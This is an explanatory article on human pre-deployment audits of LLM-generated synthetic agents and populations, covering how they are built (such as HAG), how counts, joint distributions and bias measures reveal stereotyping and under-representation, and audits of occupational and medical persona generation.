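# Human audits of synthetic agents before deployment: what they detect and what they miss

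## Synthetic agents and the case for auditing them

A synthetic agent is a simulated person. A language model produces the agent's answers or actions from a written description called a profile. The profile gives attributes such as age and income, and often a life story, opinions or earlier survey answers. Many papers call the profile, or the whole agent, a "persona". A synthetic population is a set of agents that stands in for a real group, such as the adults of one city. Researchers, companies and public bodies question synthetic populations when asking the real people would be slow, expensive or risky.

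The makers of these systems often advise users to have people check the agents before relying on them. A pre-deployment audit is a structured check of this kind, done before the synthetic population's output informs a decision. Auditors look mainly for stereotyping and under-representation. Stereotyping means giving agents traits or choices because of their group, more strongly or more uniformly than real members of the group show them. A group is under-represented when its share of the synthetic population is smaller than its share of the population being simulated.

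### How a synthetic agent is made

The developer first needs a set of attributes, which can come from a census, a survey or a language model. A person or, more often, a model then turns the attributes into a profile. The profile and a question or task go into the instructions of the model that plays the agent.

The simplest synthetic agent can be described in one sentence. FiftyPlusOne's *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026), a policy statement from a website that averages opinion polls, gives the example of asking a model what it would say if it were a white man aged 30 to 44, without a college education, living in Virginia on 50,000 to 100,000 dollars a year. Shea, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, build more detailed agents that simulate customers to test companies' chatbots. Their system chooses each customer's attributes together, so that the job fits the industry,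 and a model writes them up as a description. A template then adds a goal, such as buying a cleaning robot, and some of the company's product information, because a real customer would probably have read the website. A badly designed agent can cause the company to miss a bug in its chatbot.

The amount of detail in a profile affects how much an agent relies on group membership. Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Need for a Socially-Grounded Persona Framework for User Simulation*, gave 124 people in the United States a two-hour, 141-item questionnaire and built agents from different parts of their answers. Demographic similarity explained only about 1.5% of the variation in how alike the real participants' answers were. Among agents given only demographics, it often explained more than twice as much. This is a measurable form of stereotyping, and it is unsurprising because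 a model given only someone's age, race and income has little else to go on. Fuller profiles helped, but not by much. With GPT-4o, one of the seven models in the study, agents gave their human counterpart's exact answer 35.1% of the time from demographics alone and 39.7% from the fullest profile.

### Uses in which an error would hurt someone

On 19 March 2026 Heartland Forward (2026), a non-profit policy group in Arkansas, announced "a massive, bipartisan groundswell of support" for maternal health reform. The announcement was based on responses from agents simulated by a company named Aaru. Axios reported the findings as news in *Olivia Walton* (2026) and later added a note that Aaru is an AI simulation firm.

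Heartland Forward's *Maternal Health Poll* (2026) reads like any other poll, although its respondents are synthetic agents. It reports that 75.7% of respondents support longer Medicaid cover after a birth (Medicaid is the public health insurance for Americans on low incomes), and that 51.1% of Black respondents but 28.8% of White ones are extremely concerned about maternal deaths. The summary also says that 67.7% of rural respondents reported complications in pregnancy or childbirth, either their own or those of someone close to them, though the agents have never given birth and know nobody who has. It describes Aaru's data as "exceptionally accurate" but offers no comparison with human answers. Heartland Forward notes that Black women face three times the risk of death that White women do. If a state used these simulated gaps to target its information campaign and the gaps were wrong, the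 campaign would fail to reach some of the women at greatest risk.

Health services have begun to use agents in a similar way. In *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship*, Zhu, Hou and colleagues (2026) report twelve studies for industry partners. One was meant to determine what a healthcare service in India should fix first, where a wrong answer would send money to the wrong patients. For this study, they built 900 simulated patients across three regions and three age bands, matched selected attributes to census and household survey data, and gave all of them the same questionnaire about seeking care and taking medicine.

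GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency, is more guarded about its own tool, Echo, which it described in *Before It Goes Public* in September 2026. A public officer pastes in a draft announcement, and agents built from focus-group transcripts react to it. In a trial on a wage subsidy, an agent playing a small-business owner objected to the cost, while one playing a critical intellectual asked what would change once the three years of funding ended. The agency notes that the same sentence can reassure one community and sound dismissive to another. The agents won't alert an officer to this if none of them represents the second community. GovTech Singapore therefore treats the output as hypotheses to take into focus groups with real people, which gives it at least one more chance to catch a mistake.

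### How HAG builds a population

These examples don't show where the mix of agents comes from. *HAG* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) sets out a fairly careful method for choosing it. The user supplies a topic and a number of agents, N. A language model then selects and ranks up to five attributes that matter for the topic from a list of twelve that includes gender, income, religion and ethnicity.

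The model then builds a tree. At the first branching it estimates the share of people who have each value of the top-ranked attribute. At every later branching it estimates the shares of the next attribute among people who already have the values higher up the branch. Multiplying along a branch gives the share of the whole population with that combination of values:

W(v | t) = w(v₁ | t) × w(v₂ | v₁, t) × … × w(v_L | v₁, …, v_(L−1), t)

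Here t is the topic, v₁ to v_L are the values along the branch, and each w is one of the model's estimates. The number of agents with that combination is N × W, rounded. Suppose the topic is public benefits, and the model estimates that 20% of the people concerned are over 65 and that 30% of those over 65 have low incomes. People who are over 65 and have low incomes then make up 6% of the population, or 600 of 10,000 agents. Because the model estimates income separately for each age group, the tree can represent a correlation between age and income.

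Next the program fills the places. It searches the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values, for real respondents with each combination and samples from them if there are enough. Otherwise, it takes all of them and uses a language model to invent the rest. Across the four topics for which Chen and colleagues give figures, the invented share ranged from 31.35% for game development to 35.26% for environmental issues. This share depends heavily on how much detail the user wants. In a separate test with trees of different depths, real respondents made up 66.74% of the population at six levels and only 24.55% at nine.

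On data from the social network Bluesky, HAG cut errors in the make-up of the population by an average of 37.7% compared with simply asking a model to write profiles for the topic, although a model had also inferred the reference data from users' posts. HAG fills each group with real survey respondents, but a model sets each group's share of the population, so the shares can be wrong even though the respondents are real. The model also chooses which attributes get a target. For a topic about academic life, it chose education, occupation, country, language and age, which left the numbers of women and ethnic minorities uncontrolled.

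In their ethics statement, Chen and colleagues warn that the population can inherit biases from the language model and from the survey. For "critical applications" they recommend a human-in-the-loop approach, in which people review machine output and can change or stop it. Before deployment, these reviewers should "audit generated agents for potential stereotyping or under-representation of marginalized groups".

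The recommendation is one sentence long and specifies no procedure. Chen and colleagues do not define a critical application or say who should audit the agents, how many to examine, what data to compare them with, or what finding should stop a release. (They did have sociologists check a sample of their results, but the purpose was to test their automated scoring.) They also list stereotyping and under-representation together, as if one kind of inspection would find both.

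### Faults in one agent and faults in the whole set

Suppose a city wants to test a change to its benefits before adopting it. It generates 10,000 agents to represent its adults and asks each one how the change would affect it. One group makes up 4% of the city's adults, so 400 of the agents should belong to it, but only 220 do.

An official who opens any one of the 220 profiles may find a believable person, but nothing in that profile shows that 180 others are missing. Reading all 220 would not reveal this either, unless the official counted them and knew there should be 400.

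The shortfall is hard to see in the overall result. Suppose the change would cut off benefits for 60% of the group and 10% of everyone else. With the correct 400 agents from the group, the simulation would show 1,200 people losing benefits, 240 of them from the group. With 220, it shows 1,110, of whom 132 are from the group. The city's overall figure falls only from 12% to 11.1%, which nobody is likely to question, but the number of people in the group shown losing benefits falls by 45%. Simulating more agents would not help, because the same generator asked for 100,000 would produce about 2,200 members of the group instead of 4,000. FiftyPlusOne makes a similar point about simulated polls, where going from 500 respondents to 50,000 only draws more answers from the same model and adds no information about the public.

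A reviewer can catch cruder stereotyping by reading a single profile. For example, a profile might make a woman from the group dependent on her relatives and frightened of officials when nothing else about her explains either trait. Subtler stereotyping shows only across many profiles. Some real members of the group do distrust officials, so one profile that mentions distrust is fine. If 200 of the 220 profiles mention it, together they stereotype the group, even though each would pass review on its own.

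Exaggerated differences between groups are also visible only in the set as a whole. Among the simulated patients of Zhu and colleagues, distance was a barrier to care for 86.5% of rural agents and 2.7% of urban ones. There is nothing odd about a single rural patient who finds the clinic too far away, or a single urban patient who doesn't. The model may have turned a real tendency into a rule, but a reviewer would suspect this only after comparing the two percentages. The same study classed all 212 agents with complete answers on medication as failing to take it properly, which is plausible for any one agent but not for all of them.

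Zhu and colleagues treated the two results differently. They wrote that the uniform medication result called for a look at the questionnaire and the simulation. They listed the gap in distance among their suggested priorities for further investigation, as a case for better transport for rural patients, although they had no comparable human answers to check it against. In practice, people seem likely to question a result that is obviously absurd and accept one that exaggerates something they already believe.

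The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, did have human answers for comparison. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the simulated surveys were especially prone to error for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. The survey company Verasight copied popular industry methods in four experiments and found none that could replace human respondents (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026, *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*).

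Checking one agent thoroughly does not solve the problem. *The role of AI Agents in humanitarian action* (Albrecht, 2025) describes "Ask Amina", an agent that researchers at the United Nations University built to play a refugee in a camp in Chad. Amina answered 80% of the questions correctly when tested against real survey data. That is a respectable score for a single agent, but it does not show how opinions vary within the camp or which refugees would have answered differently.

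The city therefore has to read profiles and count agents as separate tasks, and it has to compare the count with a figure from outside the generator. Suppose it had used a method like HAG and the model had estimated the group's share at 2.2%. The program would have set a target of 220 agents and met it, and its own records would show no error.

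## Choosing the groups, the reference data and the pass mark

Before the city's auditors open any profiles, they should write down the decision the simulation will inform, the groups that decision affects, the real data they will compare the agents with, and the size of error that would matter. The decision comes first because it determines much of the rest. For example, a change to benefits affects people who claim or could claim them, and a group that makes up 4% of the city's adults may make up a much larger share of those people.

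Researchers often leave these choices vague. *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 63 peer-reviewed studies that used synthetic profiles. Of these, 43% targeted an undifferentiated "general population" and only 35% discussed whether the profiles were representative. Gender was an attribute in 25 of the studies, disability in five and sexual orientation in three. Auditors can't count the disabled agents if the profiles don't record disability.

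### Three standards and one occupation

Auditors also have to decide what a correct population would look like. They can require it to match reality, so that each group has its real share of every occupation or income band. They can require equal shares, so that half the agents in every occupation are women. Or they can require group and trait to be unrelated, so that women have the same share of every occupation, whatever that share is.

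Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026), in *When LLMs Imagine People*, apply the no-link standard. They had 12 language models invent 10,000 people each and measured the association between, for example, gender and occupation with a statistic called Cramér's V:

V = √( χ² / (n × min(k − 1, r − 1)) )

Here n is the number of profiles, and k and r are the numbers of categories in the two attributes. χ² measures how far the counts depart from those expected if the attributes were unrelated. V runs from 0 for no association to 1 for the strongest possible. The method needs no real-world data, because it treats any association as bias.

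The same agents can meet one standard and fail the others. In April 2026 the chip company NVIDIA released a million synthetic profiles of Korean adults. *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity* (Bae, 2026) compared them with official statistics. Women make up 59% of the agents in service jobs and about 69% of real Korean service workers. The agents meet Bae's standard for matching reality, which allows 0.8 to 1.25 times the real share. They fail the equal-shares standard, which allows 44.4% to 55.6%. They also fail the no-link standard, because women are only about 44% of all agents with jobs in Bae's counts. Korea's real service workers would also fail the equal-shares and no-link standards.

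The agents passed the reality test largely because the band is wide, from about 56% to 87% women. With a limit of five percentage points, they would have failed all three tests.

Across all occupations, the verdict on the agents reverses depending on the standard. V for sex and occupation is 0.209 among the agents and 0.362 among real Korean workers. Someone who wants no link between sex and occupation would prefer the agents' result, while someone who wants a faithful copy of Korea would say the generator has lost much of a real pattern. *Different Bias Under Different Criteria* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2024) found the same conflict in a test that asked 17 models which of two workers an ambiguous "he" or "she" referred to. GPT-4o mini was the least balanced of the 17 and also the closest to American employment statistics.

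The city should choose reality as its standard, because the others would distort its forecast. In the earlier example, the change cuts off benefits for 60% of the group and 10% of everyone else. If the generator removed every link between group membership and the circumstances that decide who loses benefits, the simulation would show 12% of each losing them, hiding the disparity. If it gave the group half of the agents, the citywide figure would rise from 12% to 35%. Equal numbers make more sense for a company that wants to know whether its chatbot works for every kind of customer. The city could also create extra agents for a small group to see more variety, as long as it weighted them back down to the group's real share of the population before adding up the results.

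An audit can use real-world figures as its reference without endorsing them. *Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) calls official labour figures a "descriptive baseline" and warns that copying them can make existing inequities look natural. Women make up 20% of American software developers in those figures but 85% of those Google's Gemini generated for the study. Bae describes such a gap as "a fidelity signal, not a fairness verdict". Gemini's share might suit a careers brochure, but it would badly distort an estimate of how many developers will take maternity leave.

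### What the reference data leave out

Checking whether agents match the real population requires data on that population, and those data have gaps. The American labour tables that van der Linden and colleagues used list only men and women and do not combine sex with race, so they provided no benchmark for non-binary agents or for Black women. In *The Personality Trap* (2026), GPT-4o invented people to fit answers to a personality test and made about 29% of them non-binary. That share looks far too high, but the labour tables contain no figure to compare it with.

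Reference data also age. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this about the World Values Survey, from which HAG draws its real respondents. Among NVIDIA's Indian profiles, Bae found four occupation groups outside the band when using a 2023–24 labour survey and seven when using the 2011 census. For Korea, switching between official figures from 2023, 2024 and 2025 changed none of the nine verdicts. A delay of a year or two may be harmless where jobs change slowly, but a delay of more than a decade can change the results.

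Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) argue in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* that marginalised groups have no independent ground truth, because discriminatory policy helped to produce the historical data that would serve as one. Suppose the city's records show that few members of the group claim a housing benefit, because officials have been turning them away for years. Agents that reproduced the low rate would match the records, and the city might conclude that the group doesn't need the benefit, a mistake that collecting more records of the same kind would not correct.

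Luo and colleagues would therefore give such simulations no significant role in policy unless, among other preconditions, someone has checked them against what the communities report. Where nobody can make that check, they would use the simulation only for other groups and state its limits prominently in the policy record.

The objection applies more strongly to records of behaviour than to head counts. A hostile official can change how many people receive a benefit but not how many live in the city, although a census can still miss some of them. An imperfect benchmark can still expose gross errors. Gemini made 99.9% of its housekeepers Hispanic, nearly 50 percentage points above the share in the labour statistics, and no plausible flaw in those statistics explains a gap that large. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) describes a simulation of the 2024 presidential election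 in which synthetic voters produced a Democratic sweep, whereas Donald Trump won the actual election.

The city can calculate how imprecise a benchmark it can accept. If 4% of adults in a random survey of 2,000 belong to the group, the usual 95% margin of error is about 0.9 percentage points either way. In a population of 10,000 agents, that is a range of 314 to 486. An auditor could not tell from this survey whether 380 agents are too few, but could rule out 220.

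However, comparing the agents with a benchmark won't reveal an error that both contain. Shared errors are most likely when a language model has produced both the benchmark and the agents.

### HAG's inferred benchmark

To score HAG, Chen and colleagues needed to know who really takes part in each online discussion. The posts from Bluesky and the reviews from Amazon and the film site IMDb had no demographic labels, so they had GPT-4o infer each user's age, gender, education, income, occupation and social class from their writing, and treated the results as ground truth.

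Their account of the method conflicts with the prompt they print. They write that the model could return "Unknown" if the text held too few clues. The prompt restricts the model to lists of allowed values, with an instruction to "choose the most common/general option from the allowed list" if it cannot determine a value. It also includes a reminder that members of the community "may have specific characteristics", which could encourage the model to fill gaps with stereotypes. The two versions are compatible only if "Unknown" was on the lists and the model treated it as the general option. The printed prompt has a placeholder where the lists would go, so readers can't tell whether "Unknown" was included.

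The difference matters a great deal for minorities. Suppose 200 of 1,000 users belong to a minority, and 30% of each group reveal their group in their posts. The model labels those 60 minority users and 240 majority users correctly. If it then gives the other 700 the most common label, the benchmark contains 940 majority users and 60 minority users, and the minority's share falls from 20% to 6%. A generator that produced the true 20% would look badly wrong, while one that produced 6% would get a perfect score.

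Leaving out the unknown users would restore the 20% in this example, but only because minority and majority users reveal their group equally often. If 45% of minority users and 30% of majority users did so, the minority would make up 27% of the benchmark.

Studies of other models suggest that the danger is real. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) used posts from 1,000 Twitter users who had reported their demographics in a survey. Claude guessed the users' race correctly 79% of the time, the same score it would have got by always answering "White". It correctly identified 96% of White users, 17% of Black users and 22% of Hispanic users. Claude's task was harder than GPT-4o's, since Claude saw single posts and GPT-4o saw a user's history. But in *Polarization by Default* (2026), an earlier study by the same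 team, two smaller models read up to 20 or more posts per user, and the researchers still chose not to infer demographics on Bluesky because it lacked the profile biographies they relied on. Without biographies, the models detected minority status only about 30% of the time.

Instructions can make a model more cautious. Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DAIQ*, asked 18 models to infer which group the writers of neutral questions belonged to, using questions such as what to know before going on a cruise. Many models guessed, usually choosing the dominant group, but GPT-5 almost always abstained. Prompts that encouraged abstention greatly reduced guessing in other models. A prompt that asks for the most common option encourages guessing.

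To check their pipeline, Chen and colleagues had ten doctoral candidates in sociology review samples of its output, and the reviewers agreed with it 92% of the time. This is limited evidence of accuracy because the reviewers judged the model's inferences without a record of who the users really were. If the posts contain no clue, a reviewer and the model can both choose the majority label and be wrong. A high overall rate can also hide failure on small groups, as Claude's 79% did.

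The masking test is more persuasive. Chen and colleagues removed users' statements about attributes such as income or religion from their texts and ran the inference again. The model answered "Unknown" in 94.3% of cases. The printed prompt offers no such option, so the pipeline in this test evidently allowed abstention. It is unclear whether the same instructions produced the whole benchmark, and the paper does not report how many users were marked unknown or how the scoring treated them. In a third check, 95.8% of inferences stayed the same over three runs, but a model that always picked the majority would be just as consistent.

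So the benchmark may be better than the printed prompt suggests, but it still measures how closely HAG agrees with GPT-4o's reading of people's posts. The city needs reference data in which people have described themselves.

### Fixing the city's tolerances

Auditors should set a tolerance, the largest gap they will accept between the agents and the reference, before they see any results. Van der Linden and colleagues chose their labels of "small", "moderate" and "strong" to suit the range of effects they had found. That is reasonable for describing a pattern, but it would let a city judge its simulation by a standard fitted to its own results. Bae fixed a cut-off in advance, requiring the association between sex and occupation to be at least 0.7 times as strong among the agents as in Korea. The result was 0.58 when a program sorted the job titles and 0.71 to 0.73 when Bae's own review replaced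 some or all of that sorting, so an auditor free to choose the method afterwards could have reached either verdict.

The right tolerance depends on how the agents will be used. Bae considers the Korean profiles suitable for stress-testing software but not for estimating who does which job. Suppose each of the city's agents represents 50 adults and the results will determine the size of a hardship fund. A correct simulation would show 12,000 members of the group losing benefits. With only 220 agents from the group, it would show 6,600, and the fund would have no money for the other 5,400.

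Say the fund could cope with a figure up to 10% too low. The city can't check the number of losers directly, because the change hasn't happened. It can check how many agents belong to the group and how many of those have incomes low enough to qualify. Errors in the two multiply, so the auditors allow 5% for each, and 0.95 × 0.95 comes to about 0.90. They then write down the following:

| Check | Reference | Tolerance |
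|---|---|---|
| Agents from the group | Latest census: 4%, or 400 agents | 380 to 420 |
| Disabled agents from the group | Census table combining both attributes: 60 agents | 57 to 63 |
| Share of the group's agents with qualifying incomes | New survey of the group: about 70% | 66.5% to 73.5% |
| Non-binary agents | None, as the census records two sexes | No separate results |

The income check is the most expensive because it needs a new survey. The city's claim records can't replace it, because they leave out people who never applied or whom officials turned away. Measuring a share of about 70% to within 3.5 percentage points requires a random survey of roughly 660 members of the group. The city should ask local organisations to help design the survey and to say whether the answers fit their experience. If the city can afford only 200 interviews, the margin of error grows to more than six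 points, and the auditors must either accept a rougher forecast for the fund or not use the simulation to set it.

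## Checking who is missing or over-counted

A program can carry out the first two checks in the city's table by counting profiles. The census implies 400 agents from the group, and the program finds 220. Even a generator with exactly the right mix would not produce 400 every time if it drew agents at random. Its count would vary from run to run, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of

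√(10,000 × 0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 19.6 agents

The shortfall of 180 is about nine standard errors, which rules out chance. The count settles the matter without any human reading.

Standard errors are less useful for deciding whether a gap matters. Among a million profiles, even a trivial gap can span several standard errors. Bae found that every province's share of NVIDIA's Korean profiles differed from the official share by more than two standard errors, although the average gap was only 0.06 percentage points. The city's tolerances, by contrast, are so tight for a population of 10,000 that a faultless generator drawing at random would miss the range of 380 to 420 in about 30% of runs, and the range of 57 to 63 disabled members of the group in about 65%. The city can avoid these false alarms by setting a quota for each group, as HAG does.

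### Measuring the gap

The table below applies six common measures to the city's agents, which are sorted into two categories, the group and everyone else. In the formulas, p is a category's real share, q is its share among the agents, and m is the average of p and q.

| Measure | Calculation | Result for the city |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage-point gap | q − p | 2.2 − 4 = −1.8 points |
| Relative gap | (q − p) / p | −1.8 / 4 = −45% |
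| Total variation distance | ½ Σ \|q − p\| | ½ (0.018 + 0.018) = 0.018 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m) | 0.002 |
| Shannon entropy | −Σ p log₂ p, and the same for q | 0.24 in reality, 0.15 among the agents |
| Share of the commonest category | Largest p, largest q | 96% in reality, 97.8% among the agents |

Total variation distance and Jensen-Shannon divergence both run from 0, for identical populations, to 1, for populations with no category in common. The city's agents score close to 0 on both, which suggests a nearly perfect match. Only the relative gap clearly shows that almost half the group is missing, so auditors should always calculate it for small groups.

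Averaging makes the problem worse. Chen and colleagues score HAG by the average Jensen-Shannon divergence over all attributes. If the city averaged over five attributes and the other four matched perfectly, its score would fall from 0.002 to 0.0004. HAG's average on the Bluesky data was 0.345, which also doesn't show which groups are missing.

Entropy and the share of the most common category measure variety. Entropy is 0 when everyone is in one category and highest when all categories are equally common, which gives 1 for two categories and 2 for four. Neither measure depends on which category is which. A population that is 70% women has the same entropy as one that is 30% women, so a generator could reverse the real proportions and still match the real population's variety exactly.

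The share of any subgroup made up of the categories can be wrong by at most the total variation distance. Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, applied this limit to the million Korean profiles. They divided the profiles into 204 combinations of sex, age band and province and found a distance of 0.0181 from the official register of residents for April 2026. So the share of women over 70 in Seoul, for example, can't be off by more than 1.81 percentage points.

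The city's distance is practically the same as that of the Korean profiles, even though the city is missing 45% of one group. A limit in percentage points gives little protection to a group that makes up only 4% of the population. The Korean profiles match their population better than the city's agents do. Song and Hong also calculated the weight that would bring each combination up or down to its official share. The largest was 1.235, so the most under-represented combination was about 19% short.

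The reference date matters a great deal here, though it hardly mattered for Korean occupations. Against the 2024 census of Korean nationals, the limit falls from 1.81 points to 0.56. People aged 70 and over made up 15.2% of the profiles, the same as their share of registered adults in January 2025, but that share had risen to 16.3% by April 2026. An auditor using the later register would conclude that the generator had under-represented older people, when it may have copied an earlier population. The profiles are still out of date for simulating Korea in 2026, but newer data or weighting would fix that, with no need to look for a bias against older people.

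### When every total is right

Suppose the city repairs its generator and now has exactly 400 agents from the group. It also has 1,200 disabled agents, which matches the census. Each attribute's marginal distribution (the shares of its values, taken alone) is correct. The joint distribution, which gives the share of each combination of attributes, can still be badly wrong:

| Combination | Census, scaled to 10,000 | Agents |
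|---|---|---|
| In the group, disabled | 60 | 0 |
| In the group, not disabled | 340 | 400 |
| Not in the group, disabled | 1,140 | 1,200 |
| Not in the group, not disabled | 8,460 | 8,400 |

The agents include no disabled members of the group, who are perhaps the people a change to benefits would hurt most. A less extreme undercount is probably more common. For example, if the generator made 12% of all agents disabled regardless of group, it would produce about 48 disabled members, below the city's range of 57 to 63.

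The Korean profiles include about the right number of young men but hardly any conscripts. Korean men have to do military service, and Bae estimates from population and enlistment figures that 26% to 29% of men aged 19 to 22 are serving at any time. In the profiles, 1.13% of men aged 19 to 25 are on active duty, a smaller share than the 1.70% of men aged 31 to 35. The profiles would therefore be useless for testing a change to conscripts' pay. In NVIDIA's American profiles, about half of the construction labourers are women, compared with about 4% in reality.

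NVIDIA's documentation partly discloses the cause by stating that sex, income, education and field of study influence an agent's occupation independently. Bae suggests using such statements as a list of combinations to check, which is an easy way to find likely faults. HAG's tree is meant to avoid this kind of fault, but Chen and colleagues' divergence score compares one attribute at a time, so it doesn't test whether the tree avoids it.

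Auditors can't check every combination of attributes. When Bae divided the million Korean profiles by sex, age band and province, the smallest combination contained 278 of them. Adding education and occupation left 89,215 profiles in combinations with fewer than five members. Wide categories can also hide gaps. Song and Hong put everyone aged 70 and over into one band and found no empty combinations. Bae used single years of age and found that every province had too many men aged 99 and none of some ages between 90 and 97. The city therefore has to choose in advance the combinations that its decision affects and look at the table of counts itself, because a measure of association summarises how strongly two attributes are related but doesn't show which people are missing.

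### An audit of four models and 41 occupations

Van der Linden and colleagues ran the largest test of what models do when nobody controls the demographic mix. They asked GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 and Mistral-medium for 10,000 profiles of people in each of 41 occupations in the United States, and DeepSeek V3.1 for 1,000 per occupation, requesting each profile in a fresh conversation. The paper gives the total as more than 1.5 million, although these numbers come to about 1.27 million. Each profile included a name, age, gender, ethnicity, salary, motivations and a biography. They compared the results with official labour statistics for 2023.

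Most models gave nearly everyone in an occupation the same gender. In the typical occupation, the more common gender's share was 100% for DeepSeek and Mistral, 99% for GPT-4 and 89% for Gemini. Average gender entropy ranged from 0.15 for Mistral to 0.45 for Gemini, compared with 0.66 in the real workforce.

Race was more varied, and Gemini's average entropy of 1.26 was close to the real 1.32. But its mix of races was wrong, with a White share 44 percentage points too low in the typical occupation, the largest shortfall of the four models. Almost all of its housekeepers and 96% of its cooks were Hispanic. The other three models exaggerated the Hispanic share of housekeepers by about as much.

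To describe the pattern across occupations, van der Linden and colleagues fitted a curve for each group:

ln( s / (1 − s) ) = α + β (r − r₀)

Here s is the group's share of a model's profiles for an occupation, r is the group's real share of that occupation, and r₀ is its real share of the median occupation. The intercept α gives the models' share in the median occupation, and comparing it with r₀ shows whether the models over- or under-represent the group there. The slope β shows how quickly the models' share rises with the real share. If it rises too quickly, the models exaggerate existing differences between occupations.

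For women, r₀ is about 36%, α is −0.85 and β is 13.26. The curve therefore gives 30% women in an occupation where the real share is 36%, about 3% where the real share is 15%, and 91% where it is 60%.

| Group | Average gap over all occupations | Gap in the typical occupation | Slope compared with reality (0 = faithful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | −31 points | −32.1 points | +1.13 |
| Black | −9 points | −10.8 points | −0.89 |
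| Hispanic | +17 points | +9.4 points | +0.43 |
| Asian | +12 points | +3.4 points | +2.10 |
| Women | Slightly positive | −6.1 points | +0.17 |

The gap for Black workers is smaller than the gap for White workers in percentage points, but much larger relative to each group's real share. In the typical occupation, Black workers' share on the curve is 0.3%, against a real share of about 11%. The models left Black workers out of most occupations and included them in a few, such as GPT-4's security guards and bus drivers, so the negative slope does not show a reduction in stereotyping.

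The 31-point White shortfall is probably overstated. American labour statistics can count one worker as both Hispanic and White, while the models nearly always gave a single label. If a model labels such a worker only as Hispanic, the comparison shows a missing White worker. The four average gaps for race add up to −11 points, but would add up to about zero if the categories didn't overlap. Double counting could therefore explain perhaps a third of the White shortfall, which still leaves a large gap.

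The same overlap explains much of what van der Linden and colleagues call a near-complete erasure of mixed-race identity. Fewer than 1% of the profiles had more than one racial or ethnic label, while the official figures imply that about 33% of cooks, for example, have more than one. According to the appendix, this 33% consists largely of Hispanic workers who also report a race. The models leave out these overlapping identities, but the official tables don't show how many workers are, say, both Black and White, so the audit can't measure how many such people are missing.

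### Why women come out both over- and under-represented

In the audit, women were over-represented on average but under-represented by 6.1 points in the typical occupation. Both can be true because the models got the majority gender wrong in 27 of the 164 model-occupation pairs, and in 20 of those they turned a mostly male occupation into a mostly female one. Women are 23% of real chefs but were a majority of the chefs generated by each of the four models. Women were 78% of Gemini's engineers, compared with a real share of 15% and about 3% predicted by the curve.

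A few gaps of this size pull the average up. They have less effect on the curve, because van der Linden and colleagues fitted it with a method that gives less weight to unusual occupations. For Gemini, their ordinary regression puts women's share about one point above the real figure in the typical occupation, while their preferred method puts it 7.6 points below. Similarly, the average gap for Asian workers is +12 points, raised by cases such as Mistral's biologists (+87), but three of the four models gave them too small a share in the typical occupation.

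This doesn't fully explain the figure for women. When van der Linden and colleagues fitted each model separately, GPT-4, DeepSeek and Mistral came out 10.7, 9.1 and 6.9 points too high in the typical occupation, and only Gemini came out too low. The combined estimate is oddly −6.1, and the paper doesn't explain why. An auditor would do better to rely on the gaps for individual occupations, because they don't depend on the choice of curve and they cover the specific occupation being simulated, such as engineering.

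The audit also used only one prompt, and other research has found that small changes of wording can alter the mix. Newer models have since replaced all four. The most important limit is that the prompt didn't ask the models to match the American workforce, and a model that writes each profile in a fresh conversation has no record of how many women it has already produced. When asked for one engineer, it may reasonably describe a typical one, but 10,000 typical engineers are a poor sample of the profession. The results are therefore a poor guide to generators that set quotas from official statistics, but are more relevant to any attribute that a generator leaves to the model, as HAG did with gender for the topic of academic life.

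### Patients invented for medical teaching

Medical teachers use language models to write practice cases. In *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 1,000 cases for each of 18 diagnoses. For sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that is more common among women and people of African ancestry, 97% of the patients were Black and 81% were Black women. For diseases that affect men and women about equally, such as COVID-19, the model mostly described men. Researchers have since repeated this audit on later models.

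Asking GPT-4 to consider how common the disease is in each group did little to correct the mix of patients. Asking it to avoid bias made it over-represent women and Black patients for every disease.

Andrew and Montalbano (2025), in *Through a Glass Darkly*, found something similar in a small study of GPT-3.5 run in 2024. At first, all 20 cystic fibrosis cases it generated were White, and all 20 cases of beta-thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder, were Mediterranean. The researchers then asked how common each disease was in other groups and requested new cases. The new cases were unrepresentative too. Only 20% of the cystic fibrosis cases were White, although the disease is far more common among White people, and none of the beta-thalassaemia cases were Mediterranean.

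Newer models show no sign of improvement. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (Docking, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied Zack and colleagues' method to o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Across the 18 conditions, the median excess of Black patients was 44 points for o3-mini and 31 for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 15 for GPT-4. The share of at least one racial group was wrong by more than 20 points in 14 conditions for o3-mini and 16 for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 12 for GPT-4. The comparison is approximate because the GPT-4 figures come from the earlier paper, not a new run.

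In a sample of 20 cases, DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning about a patient's demographics included phrases such as "more prevalent in" but no rates. This suggests that the model treated a group's higher risk as a rule about who the patient should be. Fewer than 0.1% of pairs of cases were near-duplicates in wording, so someone reading them could easily assume that the patients were as varied as the text.

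Checking one figure can also mislead. Veenhuizen and O’Malley (2025), in *Demographic biases in AI-generated simulated patient cohorts*, asked GPT-3.5 and a small GPT-4 model for 250 British patients each. Neither produced anyone under 25 or over 56, and 92.8% of the second model's patients were men. GPT-3.5's patients were 74.4% White British, exactly the census figure, but the rest included nobody from any Asian or Black group. Their average age was also close to the real one, at about 40 against 41 when estimated from the age bands, because the missing children and the missing pensioners cancelled out. (The researchers inferred ethnicity from names, which can't identify a Black patient named John Smith, so the result for ethnicity is less certain than the one for age.)

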